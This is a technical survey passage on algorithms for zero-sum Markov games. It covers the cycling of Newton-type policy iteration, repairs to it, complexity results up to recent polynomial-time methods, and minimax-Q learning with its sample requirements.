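If v is the estimated worth of F, the table at F is [[3 + 3v/4, 6 + v/4], [2 + 3v/4, 1 + 3v/4]]. Neither player ever needs to randomise in it, and the greedy moves depend only on the range in which v lies:

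| Estimate v | Greedy moves (maximiser, minimiser) | What the pair earns |
|---|---|---|
| below 6 | 1 and 1 | 12 |
| between 6 and 10 | 1 and 2 | 8 |
| above 10 | 2 and 2 | 4 |

The value of the game is 8, but Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method, started from v = 0, alternates between 12 and 4 forever. When the estimate for F is low, the minimiser accepts a loss of 3 and stays in F, for a total loss of 12 if this happens every round. When the estimate is 12, the minimiser switches to move 2 to try to end the game. The maximiser switches to move 2 as well, to keep the game going, but then collects only 1 per round. The method cycles because each player responds to an estimate that the other player's response makes wrong.

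The same failure is visible in the shape of T. In this game T(v) consists of three straight pieces with slopes 3/4, 1/4 and 3/4. The tangent at 4 meets the line T(v) = v at 12, and the tangent at 12 meets it at 4, so Newton's method keeps jumping over the middle piece, which contains the solution. This can't happen with a single maximising player. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that T also consists of flat pieces in that case, with kinks where the best action switches. But T is then a maximum of linear functions, so it bends only upwards and no tangent lies above it. A policy's total can't exceed V*, and the totals climb towards it. With two players, T can bend both ways because the value of a matrix game combines a maximum with a minimum.

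Hoffman and Karp's method solves van der Wal's game in one round. Starting from v = 0, the maximiser plays action 1 and the minimiser's best response is action 2, so the maximiser is guaranteed 8, which is the value of the game.

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak did prove that the method converges under a condition on the transitions. In each state, the probability of moving to a given next state has a largest and a smallest value over all pairs of moves. The differences between these values, summed over next states, must be at most (1−γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 that limit is about 0.01, so the condition holds only if the players' moves barely affect the next state. The condition is not necessary, since the method converges in the running example, where the sum is 2 and the limit is 1.

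### A repair that can get stuck

Filar and Tolwinski proposed a fix in 1991, using a standard safeguard for Newton's method. Their algorithm measures progress by the sum over all states of the squared difference between TV and V. It computes the same Newton step but takes the whole step only if that reduces the sum by enough. Otherwise it tries smaller and smaller fractions of the step. In van der Wal's game, the full step from 4 to 12 leaves the squared difference at 4, so the algorithm rejects it, while half the step lands exactly on 8.

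Since the sum falls in every round, the method can't cycle, and Filar and Tolwinski concluded that it converges. Their proof assumed that some fraction of the step is always small enough to reduce the sum. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, note that Pérolat and colleagues had already pointed out in 2016 that this argument requires the sum to be a smooth function of V, which it generally isn't. In *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, Badger, Huang and Petrik then used a game with three states and γ = 0.6 to show that the algorithm itself can fail.

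In state 1 of their game only the minimiser has a choice. Both moves have payoff −0.707, but one leads to state 2 and the other to state 3. The payoff is −1/2 forever in state 2 and 1/2 forever in state 3, so the minimiser should go to state 2. From V = 0 the two moves look equally good. If the program picks the move to state 3, the Newton step moves V towards the totals −1.25 for state 2 and 1.25 for state 3. Any step in that direction makes state 2 look better for the minimiser, so the greedy move at state 1 changes and the difference between TV and V there grows. For a step of size α, the sum of the squared differences over all states rises by about 0.121α + 1.129α². No fraction of the step passes the test, so the program keeps trying smaller steps forever in its first round.

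The maximiser has no choices in this game, so it is a one-player problem. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's original method reduces to Howard's policy iteration there and finds the optimal move in the next round, so the repair fails on a game that the original solves. However, the failure requires a tie at the starting point and an unlucky choice between the tied moves. In a second example by Badger and colleagues, the algorithm gets stuck from the starting values that Filar and Tolwinski prescribed, but those are equal at every state, which again produces a tie. Badger and colleagues suspect that the algorithm can also stall from other starting points, by taking ever smaller steps towards a kink, but they don't construct such a game. It is therefore unclear how often the problem occurs in practice.

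### Keeping the Newton step only when it helps

Badger and colleagues' own algorithm, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration, uses the Bellman residual to decide whether to trust a step. In each round it

1. computes the greedy policies of both players for V, and what the pair earns, U;
2. checks whether at most m sweeps of value iteration, starting from U, are sure to bring the residual down to γ times the residual of V;
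3. if so, runs as many of those sweeps as it needs and keeps the result, and otherwise discards U and replaces V by TV.

Both outcomes multiply the residual by at most γ, so the method converges from any start, in no more rounds than the guarantee for value iteration requires. Each round needs one extra linear system and, if m is positive, up to m extra sweeps. In van der Wal's game with m = 0, the step from 4 to 12 leaves the residual at 2, above the required 1.5, so the algorithm takes an ordinary sweep to 6 instead. It then reaches 8 in at most two more rounds.

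Badger and colleagues tested it on random Markov games and on three kinds of robust decision problem, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities within set limits. In the random games, each player had 1 to 10 moves in each state. The larger problems used discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The table gives median running times in seconds, with no limit on m.

| Larger problems | Value iteration | Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration |
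|---|---|---|---|
| Random Markov games, 200–1,000 states | 253 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Inventory management, 40–200 states | 23,630 | 87.2 | 84.8 |
| Gambler's ruin, 200–1,000 states | 106.6 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Gridworld, 16–400 states | 145.2 | 23.6 | 23.7 |

The new method was about 110 times as fast as value iteration on the random games and almost 280 times as fast on the inventory problems. It was only twice as fast on gambler's ruin, where a reward at the end of a long chain of states reaches the earlier states one sweep at a time. Hoffman and Karp's method was too slow for the larger problems and took roughly two to four times as long as the new method on the smaller ones. The paper's description of the speedup as "several orders of magnitude" therefore fits only some of the comparisons.

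The table also understates the difference from Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method, because medians don't reflect occasional failures. On some inventory problems, that method stopped making progress and cycled between wrong estimates. The new method is guaranteed to converge and takes almost no extra time.

The experiments may make value iteration look worse than necessary because they measure progress only by the largest change in a sweep. In the random games, play can move from any state to a fixed share of the states, which probably evens out the errors quickly. Value iteration could then stop much sooner by using the bound from the smallest and largest changes.

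Winnicki and Srikant also give a convergent variant, which applies T several times before choosing the greedy policies. They prove that with enough applications of T, it converges at an exponential rate. In van der Wal's game, applying T three times from 0 gives 6.94, which is already in the range where the greedy pair earns 8. In experiments by Badger and colleagues, this variant took 1.0 seconds on the smaller random games, against 3.4 for value iteration and 0.3 for their own method. Bertsekas gives another convergent variant in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control* (2021), but Winnicki and Srikant say it needs more storage.

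### Turn-based games have an exact finish

When only one player has a choice at each state, Hoffman and Karp's method stops after finitely many rounds with an exactly optimal pair, because deterministic policies are enough, there are finitely many of them, and the guarantee rises strictly until it reaches V*. The method is usually called strategy iteration in this setting. If the current move ties for best, the method has to keep it, or it might never stop.

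The number of policies is a poor bound on the number of rounds, because a player who owns 50 states with two moves each has 2^50 policies, about 10^15. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, proved a far better one. With n states and m moves in total over all states, the method stops after at most

(m + 1)(1 + log_(1/γ)(n²/(1−γ)))

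rounds. With 100 states, two moves at each and γ = 0.9, that is about 22,000. For a fixed γ the algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means that the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and moves, however many digits the payoffs and probabilities have. Yinyu Ye had proved a similar result for one-player problems, with a bound larger by a factor of n. Ye's proof relied on the linear program for a decision process, and Hansen and colleagues replaced it with a direct comparison of losses.

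The proof shows that the method keeps permanently discarding moves. Define the loss of a maximiser's move as the amount by which playing it once, with optimal play afterwards, falls short of V*. Let ℓ be the largest loss among the moves that the current policy uses.

- The policy loses at most ℓ per step, so its guarantee is at most ℓ/(1−γ) below V* at any state.
- After j more rounds, the shortfall is at most γ^j ℓ/(1−γ), by the rate proved above.
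- Any policy that still uses the worst move has a shortfall of at least ℓ at that move's state.

Once γ^j is smaller than 1−γ, the second and third statements contradict each other, so the worst move has disappeared and can never return. At γ = 0.9 this takes 22 rounds. The method then repeats the argument with the worst remaining move, and there are only m moves to discard. (Hansen and colleagues add up the shortfalls over all states instead of taking the largest, which puts the n² in their bound.)

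This argument fails for simultaneous moves because improving a policy usually means changing the probabilities of moves, without necessarily discarding any. In the running example, the maximiser's probability of move 1 goes from 1/4 to 5/17 to 22/73 and on towards 0.3028. Both moves stay in use throughout, so counting discarded moves doesn't bound the number of rounds. The method also never reaches the exact answer in this example, because the optimal probabilities are irrational.

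Even for turn-based games, the theorem requires γ to be fixed. Its bound grows roughly as 1/(1−γ), and Friedmann constructed games in which strategy iteration takes exponentially many rounds when γ is part of the input.

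## How hard is it to compute the value when γ is close to one?

The iteration bounds for value iteration and strategy iteration both grow roughly as 1/(1−γ). Complexity theorists count an algorithm as fast if its running time is at most polynomial in the length of its input in bits, and neither bound meets this standard. For example, the discount factor 1 − 2⁻⁶⁰ takes about 60 bits to write down, but with payoffs between 0 and 1, value iteration may need 5 × 10¹⁹ sweeps to bring the error below 0.01. At a billion sweeps per second, this would take about 1,700 years, and each further bit in γ would roughly double the time.

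Discount factors this close to one come from games without discounting. In a simple stochastic game, a model that Anne Condon studied in 1992, a token moves around a graph. The maximiser chooses the next position at some points, the minimiser at others, and a coin flip decides at the rest. The maximiser wins if the token ever reaches a target. To turn this into a discounted game, we let play stop at each step with probability 1 − γ, which may have to be extremely small to keep the value nearly the same. Suppose the token needs 50 heads in a row to reach the target and returns to the start after any tails. It reaches the target with probability 1, but only after 2.25 × 10¹⁵ flips on average. Even at γ = 0.9999999, a prize of 1 at the target is worth less than 10⁻⁸ after discounting.

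How hard the value is to compute depends on the kind of game and on the accuracy we want:

- In a turn-based game, V* is a list of fractions, and we can ask for it exactly.
- In any zero-sum Markov game, we can ask for V* to within ε, in time polynomial in the number of digits of ε.
- With simultaneous moves, V* is usually irrational, so the exact problem becomes a yes-or-no question: is V*(s) at least α, for a given fraction α?

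An approximation algorithm can also be used to solve turn-based games exactly. Some pair of deterministic policies is optimal in these games, and its values solve a linear system with rational coefficients, so each V*(s) is a fraction whose denominator has at most polynomially many digits. Two different fractions with denominators up to D are at least 1/D² apart, so a close enough approximation determines V*(s). For example, a fraction with denominator at most 50 that lies within 0.0001 of 0.6667 must be 2/3.

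### Exact values contain sums of square roots

In the running example, V*(A) = (2√13 − 4)/3 is at least 1.07 exactly when √13 is at least 3.605. Squaring both sides shows that this holds, because 3.605² is slightly less than 13. Such comparisons become hard when a value contains many square roots.

This example keeps the states A and B and γ = 1/2 but changes the payoffs in A. If both players choose 1, nobody pays and play stays in A. If their choices differ, the minimiser pays 1 and play moves to B. If both choose 2, nobody pays and play moves to B. With v = V*(A), the table at A is [[v/2, 1], [1, 0]] and its value is 1/(2 − v/2), so Shapley's equation gives V*(A) = 2 − √2.

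Other payoffs give values with other square roots. Let n be any whole number that isn't a perfect square, let S be √n rounded up, and let κ = (S² − n)/S. If the payoff is κ − S/2 when both players choose 1, S/2 when only the minimiser chooses 2, κ when only the maximiser chooses 2, and 0 when both choose 2, then V*(A) = S − √n.

Now add a state with no choices and no payoff, from which play moves to one of k such games with equal probability. Its value is a constant minus a multiple of √n₁ + … + √n_k. Deciding whether this value reaches a threshold therefore means comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, which is the square-root-sum problem. Such sums can be very close together, as with √10 + √11 and √5 + √18, which differ by about 0.0002. Nobody has proved that polynomially many digits are always enough to tell two sums apart. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic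 Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) describes it as a long-standing open question whether the problem is even in NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly. The difficulty does not come from a long horizon, since the discount factor here is 1/2.

Short proofs do exist if they may contain arbitrary real numbers. By the bracketing rule from Shapley's argument, any list V with TV ≥ V is a lower bound on V*. A proof that V*(s) ≥ α therefore needs only such a list with V(s) ≥ α and, at each state, a mixture that earns at least V there against every column. A list with TV ≤ V and V(s) < α proves that V*(s) < α. Both kinds of proof are solutions to systems of polynomial inequalities. The class ∃ℝ consists of the problems that reduce to asking whether such a system has a real solution, so it contains both the threshold question for discounted games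 and its negation. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis also placed the computation of V* itself in FIXP, the class of problems that ask for an exact fixed point of a continuous function built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima.

Asadi and Chatterjee prove the same ∃ℝ bounds for undiscounted simultaneous-move games in which the maximiser wants to reach a target or maximise the long-run average payoff. They also prove that the threshold question is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short program of additions, subtractions and multiplications ends with a positive number. Running the program is impractical because 30 squarings turn 2 into a number with about a billion binary digits. The square-root-sum problem reduces to PosSLP, so this is a stronger hardness result than the earlier one.

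### Why turn-based games looked easier

Condon proved that when the maximiser can win a simple stochastic game with probability above one half, one of the maximiser's deterministic policies serves as a short proof. Once we fix that policy, the minimiser faces a one-player problem, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. A policy for the minimiser proves the opposite answer in the same way. The problem therefore lies in both NP and coNP, the class in which no-answers have short proofs. If it were NP-hard, the two classes would be equal, which few theorists believe. Linear programming was also known to be in both classes before Leonid Khachiyan found a polynomial-time algorithm for it in 1979.

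For turn-based discounted games, the problem even lies in UP and coUP, where each answer has exactly one valid proof. V* can serve as that proof because a program can check TV = V with a few comparisons, and no other list of values passes since the fixed point is unique. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, note that this is the simplest way to show that the problem lies in both classes.

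With simultaneous moves, we can check a rounded version V of V* by computing TV, which takes one linear program per state. If no value changes by more than ε(1−γ), V is within ε of V*. When 1−γ = 2⁻ᵇ, the rounded values need only about b extra binary digits each. Approximating V* is therefore a search problem that always has a solution and whose solutions are easy to check, which puts it in the class TFNP.

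The problem belongs to two subclasses of TFNP, PPAD and UEOPL. In PPAD, a solution exists because a path in a huge graph that has one end must have another, and Etessami and Yannakakis showed that approximating V* is in this class. In UEOPL, there is only one path, and a counter rises along it, which makes the solution unique. Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues (2025) proved that finding fixed points of monotone contractions such as T is in this smaller class. These results are evidence that a fast algorithm might exist, but they don't provide one. Nobody found one for more than thirty years, although randomised algorithms with subexponential running times for turn-based games date from the 1990s.

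Andersson and Miltersen (2009) proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games, which are turn-based and undiscounted, would give one for turn-based discounted games with γ written in binary, and vice versa.

### Using only monotonicity

Researchers have tried to use both the monotonicity and the contraction of T, and *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) reviews this work. Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2020) used monotonicity. They restrict every V(s) to a grid of multiples of a small step δ and round TV down to the grid. The rounded operator is still monotone, so it has a fixed point V on the grid by Tarski's fixed-point theorem. There, TV exceeds V by less than δ, so V is within δ/(1−γ) of V*.

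With one state, binary search finds this point. With two states, we can run a binary search over the first value and, for each guess, another over the second. Nesting searches over d states takes about (log N)^d evaluations, where N is the number of grid points per state. Ten states with 60 binary digits each need 60¹⁰, or 6 × 10¹⁷. The best later algorithm takes about 5^d (log N)^(log d) evaluations. Chen, Gao and colleagues, who found it, also proved that any algorithm that can only evaluate a monotone map must sometimes make about (log N)^(c log d) evaluations for some constant c > 0, even if the fixed point is unique. This bound grows faster than any polynomial in d and log N. An algorithm that only evaluates T must therefore use the contraction property to do better.

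### The state with the largest error

Let s be the state where V is furthest from V*, and suppose V(s) is too high by D. By the contraction property, (TV)(s) is at most V*(s) + γD, which is less than V(s), so a sweep lowers the value at s. If V(s) is too low, the sweep raises it. This holds however close γ is to 1, although the step may be tiny.

A sweep may move states other than the one with the largest error in the wrong direction. In the running example, suppose V(A) = 1.1 and V(B) = 1, which are too high by 0.03 and 1. A sweep lowers V(B) to 0.5 but raises V(A) to 1.28, because the overestimate of V(B) makes mismatches look better than they are. One evaluation of T gives the correct direction for the state with the largest error, but we can't tell from it which state that is.

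This still rules out many candidates for V*. A list can't be V* if, at the state where it differs most from the list we evaluated, the evaluation moved the value away from it. Chen, Li and Yannakakis proved in 2024 that every set of remaining candidates has a balanced point, where an evaluation eliminates a substantial share of the set whatever the result. About d² log(1/ε) evaluations therefore suffice. They later reduced this to d log(1/ε), and neither bound depends on γ. In a game, γ matters only through the accuracy, because the lists must be accurate to about ε(1−γ) once we scale them to fit in a unit cube. The number of evaluations therefore grows with log(1/(1−γ)) rather than 1/(1−γ).

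Finding the balanced point was the obstacle. Chen and colleagues' method searched for it by brute force, which could take (1/ε)^d steps between two evaluations. In 2026 they showed how to split the problem instead, by dividing the states into two groups. An outer search proposes values for the second group, and for each proposal an inner search solves the smaller game in which reaching the second group ends play with the proposed payoff. The total number of evaluations is the product of the numbers the two searches need. Because the inner answers are only approximate, the method must also keep them consistent with each other, which it does by confining each new answer to a box around the earlier ones.

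Feodorov and Haslebacher (2026) applied the splitting repeatedly, down to about √d groups of √d states. Each group takes polynomially many evaluations and roughly d^√d other steps, and multiplying the polynomial factors from √d groups also gives an exponent of order √d. Their running time is (d log(1/ε))^(O(√d)), the first subexponential bound for such maps and the first deterministic one for simple stochastic games.

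### Quasipolynomial time

In October 2026 Soleymani and Farina reduced the exponent from about √d to about log² d. Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on V* for each state, with the same gap between the bounds in every state. Each round removes the top or bottom eighth of every interval. Removing an eighth is a mistake only if V* at that state lies in it, so either choice is safe when V* lies in the middle three quarters. Each round shrinks the intervals to 7/8 of their width, so each decimal digit of accuracy takes about 17 rounds, whatever γ is.

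The algorithm therefore has to detect, for each state, when the true value is near an end of its interval. It starts with a test that works only when the value is extely close to an end. The test splits the states into a half with narrow intervals and a half with wide ones. It fixes the values in one half at their interval midpoints and solves for the other half recursively, then swaps the halves, repeats the process and combines the answers. Boosting, a technique from machine learning, then combines many of these weak tests by majority vote into one that works for the whole eighth.

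The running time is (log 1/((1−γ)ε))^(C log² d) for some constant C. Such a bound is called quasipolynomial because its exponent grows only as a power of a logarithm. It applies to every contraction in the maximum norm, so the algorithm solves simple stochastic games exactly and approximates the values of Shapley's simultaneous-move games.

At the same time, OpenAI released its own quasipolynomial algorithms, which an internal model had found. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists them as one family, covering games with long-run average payoffs and parity games, a related class of games that is important in program verification. Soleymani and Farina point out that these algorithms require the games' operators to be monotone, whereas their own algorithm works for maps that aren't monotone.

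### Polynomial time

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the ellipsoid method Khachiyan used runs in polynomial time, but its number of arithmetic operations grows with the number of digits in the data. In OpenAI's algorithm, the number of operations doesn't depend on the number of digits.

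This speeds up the one-player subproblems of Markov games, which are Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process can be written as a linear program that finds the smallest V that is, in every state, at least the value of every action. The new algorithm solves this program in strongly polynomial time for every γ, whereas the bounds of Ye and of Hansen and colleagues are strongly polynomial only for fixed γ. Best responses and the Nash gap of any pair of stationary strategies can therefore also be computed in strongly polynomial time for every γ.

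The linear program doesn't extend to two players, even in turn-based games. V(s) must be at least the value of every action at the maximiser's states, and at most the value of every action at the minimiser's states. Minimising the sum of V(s) over all states pushes V(s) down to the largest action value at the maximiser's states, but lets it fall below the smallest action value at the minimiser's states. Maximising the sum instead lets V(s) rise above the largest action value at the maximiser's states.

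The turn-based problem was settled the same month. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information next to the linear programming result. Papers that describe simple stochastic games as a major open problem, including Asadi and Chatterjee's, predate this news.

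A more general result also covers simultaneous moves. In *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) adapted the search procedure from OpenAI's work on linear programming to fixed points. The procedure searches for a point with d coordinates using only a direction for each coordinate, and only the direction for the coordinate with the largest error is reliable. A sweep of T provides exactly this information.

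The procedure simulates a betting market. Each bettor holds a fixed guess about the solution at a few coordinates, and the pool contains every possible guess. In each round the procedure proposes the point at which the bets balance, so the bettors' total wealth can't grow, whatever directions it receives in response. If the proposal is badly off, the bettors with correct guesses gain by a fixed proportion on average. Their wealth can never exceed the total, so with N bettors the number of bad rounds is at most proportional to log N. N is exponential in the number of digits, but log N is manageable, and the program avoids listing every bettor by grouping those with equal wealth.

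The procedure calls itself to search for a point better than the proposal, then uses the direction from the proposal to that point to settle the bets. The recursion is only about log d levels deep, and each call below the first level makes the same fixed number of further calls, so the total number of calls is polynomial in d.

Lu and colleagues prove that this finds the fixed point of any contraction with factor 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, to within 2^(−q), in time polynomial in d, b and q. Maps that merely never increase distances also work, because multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 makes them contractions. Lu and colleagues use the result for turn-based games, but applying it to T takes only a change of scale. If no payoff exceeds R in absolute value, define

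f(u) = ((1−γ)/R) · T( (R/(1−γ)) · u )

T maps lists with entries between −R/(1−γ) and R/(1−γ) to other such lists, so f maps the cube [−1, 1]^|S| into itself. The map f multiplies distances by at most γ, and its fixed point is (1−γ)V*/R. Evaluating f means solving one linear program per state, which takes polynomial time. To find V* to within ε, we need the fixed point of f to within ε(1−γ)/R. If 1−γ = 2⁻ᵇ, that accuracy requires b + log₂(R/ε) binary digits.

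So we can approximate the value of Shapley's game in polynomial time, even when γ is part of the input. Soleymani and Farina had pointed out in October that this would follow from a polynomial-time algorithm for such contractions. For γ = 1 − 2⁻⁶⁰, payoffs between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.01, the search needs 67 binary digits of accuracy, whereas value iteration needs 5 × 10¹⁹ sweeps. Finding a near-equilibrium takes more accuracy. If V has error ε, its greedy policies have a Nash gap of at most 4γε/(1−γ), so for γ = 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, computing V to b + 2 more digits makes the gap as small as the error first allowed in the value.

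### Polynomial does not mean fast

The number of evaluations of f in Lu and colleagues' proof grows as d⁶⁰. In a two-state game like the running example, the calls nest seven levels deep, with more than half a million calls per level, for a total of over 10⁴⁰ evaluations. For such a game, value iteration needs fewer sweeps than that unless 1−γ is below about 10⁻³⁸. These constants come from a proof and may well become much smaller. For now, the algorithm settles the theoretical question but is not practical, and the policy-based methods of the previous section remain the sensible choice.

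A separate line of research tries to explain why those methods are usually fast. Smoothed analysis measures the expected running time after adding a little random noise to the payoffs, so rare, carefully constructed bad cases have little effect on the result. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) covers turn-based games without chance moves, with either discounted or long-run average payoffs. Soleymani and Farina report that two groups independently found algorithms for these games with polynomial smoothed running times on any graph, whereas earlier work had needed a condition on the graph.

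Another open question for turn-based games is whether the number of operations must depend on the number of digits in the data. Lu and colleagues' main theorem removes this dependence when the game has few chance positions. When there are no chance positions, their algorithm keeps a policy for each player and computes the values these policies guarantee, L for the maximiser and U for the minimiser. It then solves one fixed-point problem centred on the midpoint of L and U and switches actions where the solution shows an improvement. Each round at least halves the largest difference between U and L, whatever γ is. The possible differences fall into polynomially many ranges of magnitude, and halving passes through each range in polynomially many rounds, so the difference reaches zero in polynomially many rounds.

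A chance position makes this slower. Lu and colleagues replace it with an end state of unknown value x, solve the remaining game symbolically, and determine x from the equation at that position. Each chance position roughly squares the running time. For a game of size N with k chance positions, the bound is N^(O(2^k)), which is polynomial only if k is fixed.

The new method is not known to solve undiscounted simultaneous-move games in polynomial time, for a different reason. To approximate their values through discounted games, we may need discount factors so close to 1 that 1−γ is about 2^(−2^n) for a game of size n. Such a number takes 2^n bits to write down, so a method that is polynomial in the number of bits takes exponential time. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that approximating the value is still in TFNP for these discount factors, and hence for long-run averages, which means that short,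 quickly checkable solutions always exist. Whether we can find them in polynomial time is open. It is also open whether we can compare the exact value with a threshold in polynomial time, because we don't know whether polynomially many digits are always enough to tell a sum of square roots from its threshold.

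## Can players learn the solution without knowing the game?

Every method so far needs the payoffs r and the transition probabilities P to fill in the tables M_s(V). Players who know neither can still choose a and b in state s, receive a payoff and see which state comes next. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that improve by trial and error, have turned T into rules that use only these observations.

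### From the operator to a learning rule

A player who has learned only the list V can't act on it, because without r and P there is no table to solve. The remedy is to learn the tables themselves. Write Q*(s,a,b) for the entry of M_s(V*) for the moves a and b:

Q*(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a,b) V*(s′), with V*(s) = val[Q*(s,·,·)]

Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed starting from any guess Q and correcting one entry after every step of play. If the players choose a and b in state s, the payoff is r and the next state is s′, the rule is

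Q(s,a,b) ← (1−α) Q(s,a,b) + α ( r + γ val[Q(s′,·,·)] )

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the new target. Littman called the rule minimax-Q because it uses val in place of the maximum in Q-learning, a one-player method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The learner doesn't need to estimate P, because next states already occur with the probabilities in P.

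The targets are noisy when the next state is random. In the stopping version of the running example, a match on move 1 gives a reward of 3, and a coin flip decides whether play continues from A, which has value 1.070. Even with a perfect table, the target is sometimes 4.070 and sometimes 3, and the average, 3.535, is the correct entry. If α is 1/n at the nth update of an entry, the entry is the average of its targets so far.

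The rule averages the entries before solving the table, and this order matters. The coin game with prizes 1 and 2 is worth 2/3. Suppose a player knows the first prize only through a noisy reading that is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Solving the table for each reading gives values of 0 and 1, which average to 1/2. Averaging the readings first gives the correct table and the correct value.

### Why it converges

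Littman could not prove convergence in 1994, as he recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*. The proof came in Littman and Szepesvári (1996), *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, and Szepesvári and Littman (1999), in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, extended the analysis to other learning rules. Minimax-Q converges to Q* with probability 1 if γ < 1, the payoffs have finite variance, and two further conditions hold:

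- Play tries every pair of moves in every state infinitely often.
- The learning rates at each entry add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

The infinite sum lets new evidence outweigh any bad starting guess, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die out.

The proof handles the noise and the moving target separately. If the targets used the true V*(s′) instead of the learner's own estimate, each entry would be a weighted average of random numbers with mean Q*(s,a,b), and a classical theorem of Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro shows that it would converge to that mean. The real targets use val[Q(s′,·,·)]. If no entry of Q is off by more than D, this value is within D of V*(s′) by the inequality for tables, so the mean of the targets is within γD of Q*(s,a,b). After enough updates, every entry is within about γD of its true value,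 later within γ²D, and so on. This is the same contraction argument as before, with averaging in place of exact sweeps.

The target uses the value of the learner's own table, whatever the opponent does next, so minimax-Q reaches the same Q* against a weak opponent as against a strong one. But the opponent affects which entries the learner visits. Littman notes in the retrospective that an uncooperative opponent may confine the learner to a small part of the state space, and then the first condition fails.

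Ordinary Q-learning keeps one number for each of its own moves and ignores the opponent's. Against a fixed stationary opponent, the game is a Markov decision process for the learner, and Q-learning converges to a best response. If the opponent adapts, the payoffs and transitions keep changing, so the learner's estimates average over strategies the opponent no longer uses. Even if its estimates converged, the learner could still be exploited. Against the optimal minimiser in the running example, both of the maximiser's moves are worth 1.070, so a Q-learner settles on whichever happens to have the higher estimate and plays it every time. An opponent who notices can hold it to 0.

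### Littman's soccer game

Littman tested the two rules on a soccer game played on a 4×5 grid. Each player moves one square or stands still, and the two moves take effect in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put and loses the ball. Carrying the ball into the goal scores one point and resets the board. The discount factor γ is 0.9. A defender can block any deterministic attack forever, so an attacker has to randomise.

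Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, with a random move on 20% of steps. One minimax-Q learner and one Q-learner trained against an opponent who moved at random, and one of each trained against a copy of itself. Littman then froze the policies and tested each against three opponents: a random player, a hand-written deterministic program, and a challenger trained by Q-learning to beat that policy. The table gives the share of completed games that each policy won.

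| Opponent | Minimax-Q, trained against random | Minimax-Q, trained against itself | Q-learning, trained against random | Q-learning, trained against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Hand-written program | 48.1% | 53.7% | 26.1% | 76.3% |
| Trained challenger | 35.0% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row comes closest to measuring what a policy guarantees. Both Q-learners lost every completed game to their challengers, including the one that had beaten the hand-written program three times out of four. Littman attributed that earlier success to luck, because the policy happened to contain a perfect defence against that program.

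The minimax-Q policies were not optimal either, since the game is symmetric and an optimal policy would at least break even against any opponent. Littman judged the self-trained policy beatable "but only barely so", which seems generous when it won only 37.5% of its games against its challenger. It probably had too little training data. The game has 760 states, counting the players' positions and who has the ball, and 25 pairs of moves in each, so the Q-table has 19,000 entries. A million steps would update each entry about 53 times if play were spread evenly across them, but it isn't. The challengers were also only Q-learners, so a better opponent might have won more often.

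### How much data does it take?

The convergence theorem does not give the number of steps needed. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of getting data: querying a simulator at will, playing the game, and studying a fixed record of past play. The simulator is the easiest case because the learner can sample the next state for any state and any pair of moves without first having to reach that state.

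Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games...*, analysed the obvious method. Draw N next states for every s, a and b, use the observed frequencies as estimates of P, and solve the estimated game with value iteration or any other method. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the players have m and n moves, the total number of samples needed to find V* to within ε is, up to constants and logarithms,

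|S|mn / ((1−γ)³ε²)

Values can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so an average of N sampled values is off by about 1/((1−γ)√N). By the bound for errors in every sweep, this error must stay below ε(1−γ), which gives N of about 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²). The sharper analysis saves a factor of 1/(1−γ) because the variance can't be at its maximum in every round. The discounted variances of the single steps add up to the variance of the total discounted payoff, which is at most 1/(1−γ)².

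For a game the size of Littman's soccer, with γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 1.9 billion samples. The same number is enough to find an ε-Nash pair, without the extra loss that usually comes from acting on approximate values. But Zhang and colleagues prove this only for solvers whose mixed strategies change little when the values do, which ordinary linear programming doesn't ensure.

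Minimax-Q probably uses more samples than necessary. It is the same as Q-learning when the minimiser has only one move, and Chen and colleagues report that standard versions of Q-learning use more samples than necessary in some one-player problems.

### From the product of the action counts to their sum

The factor mn comes from sampling every cell of every table, but checking an equilibrium doesn't require every cell. To bound the gap of a pair of mixtures (x, y) in one table, we need only the average payoff of each row against y and of each column against x, which is m + n averages. With 100 moves per player, that is 200 averages instead of 10,000 cells.

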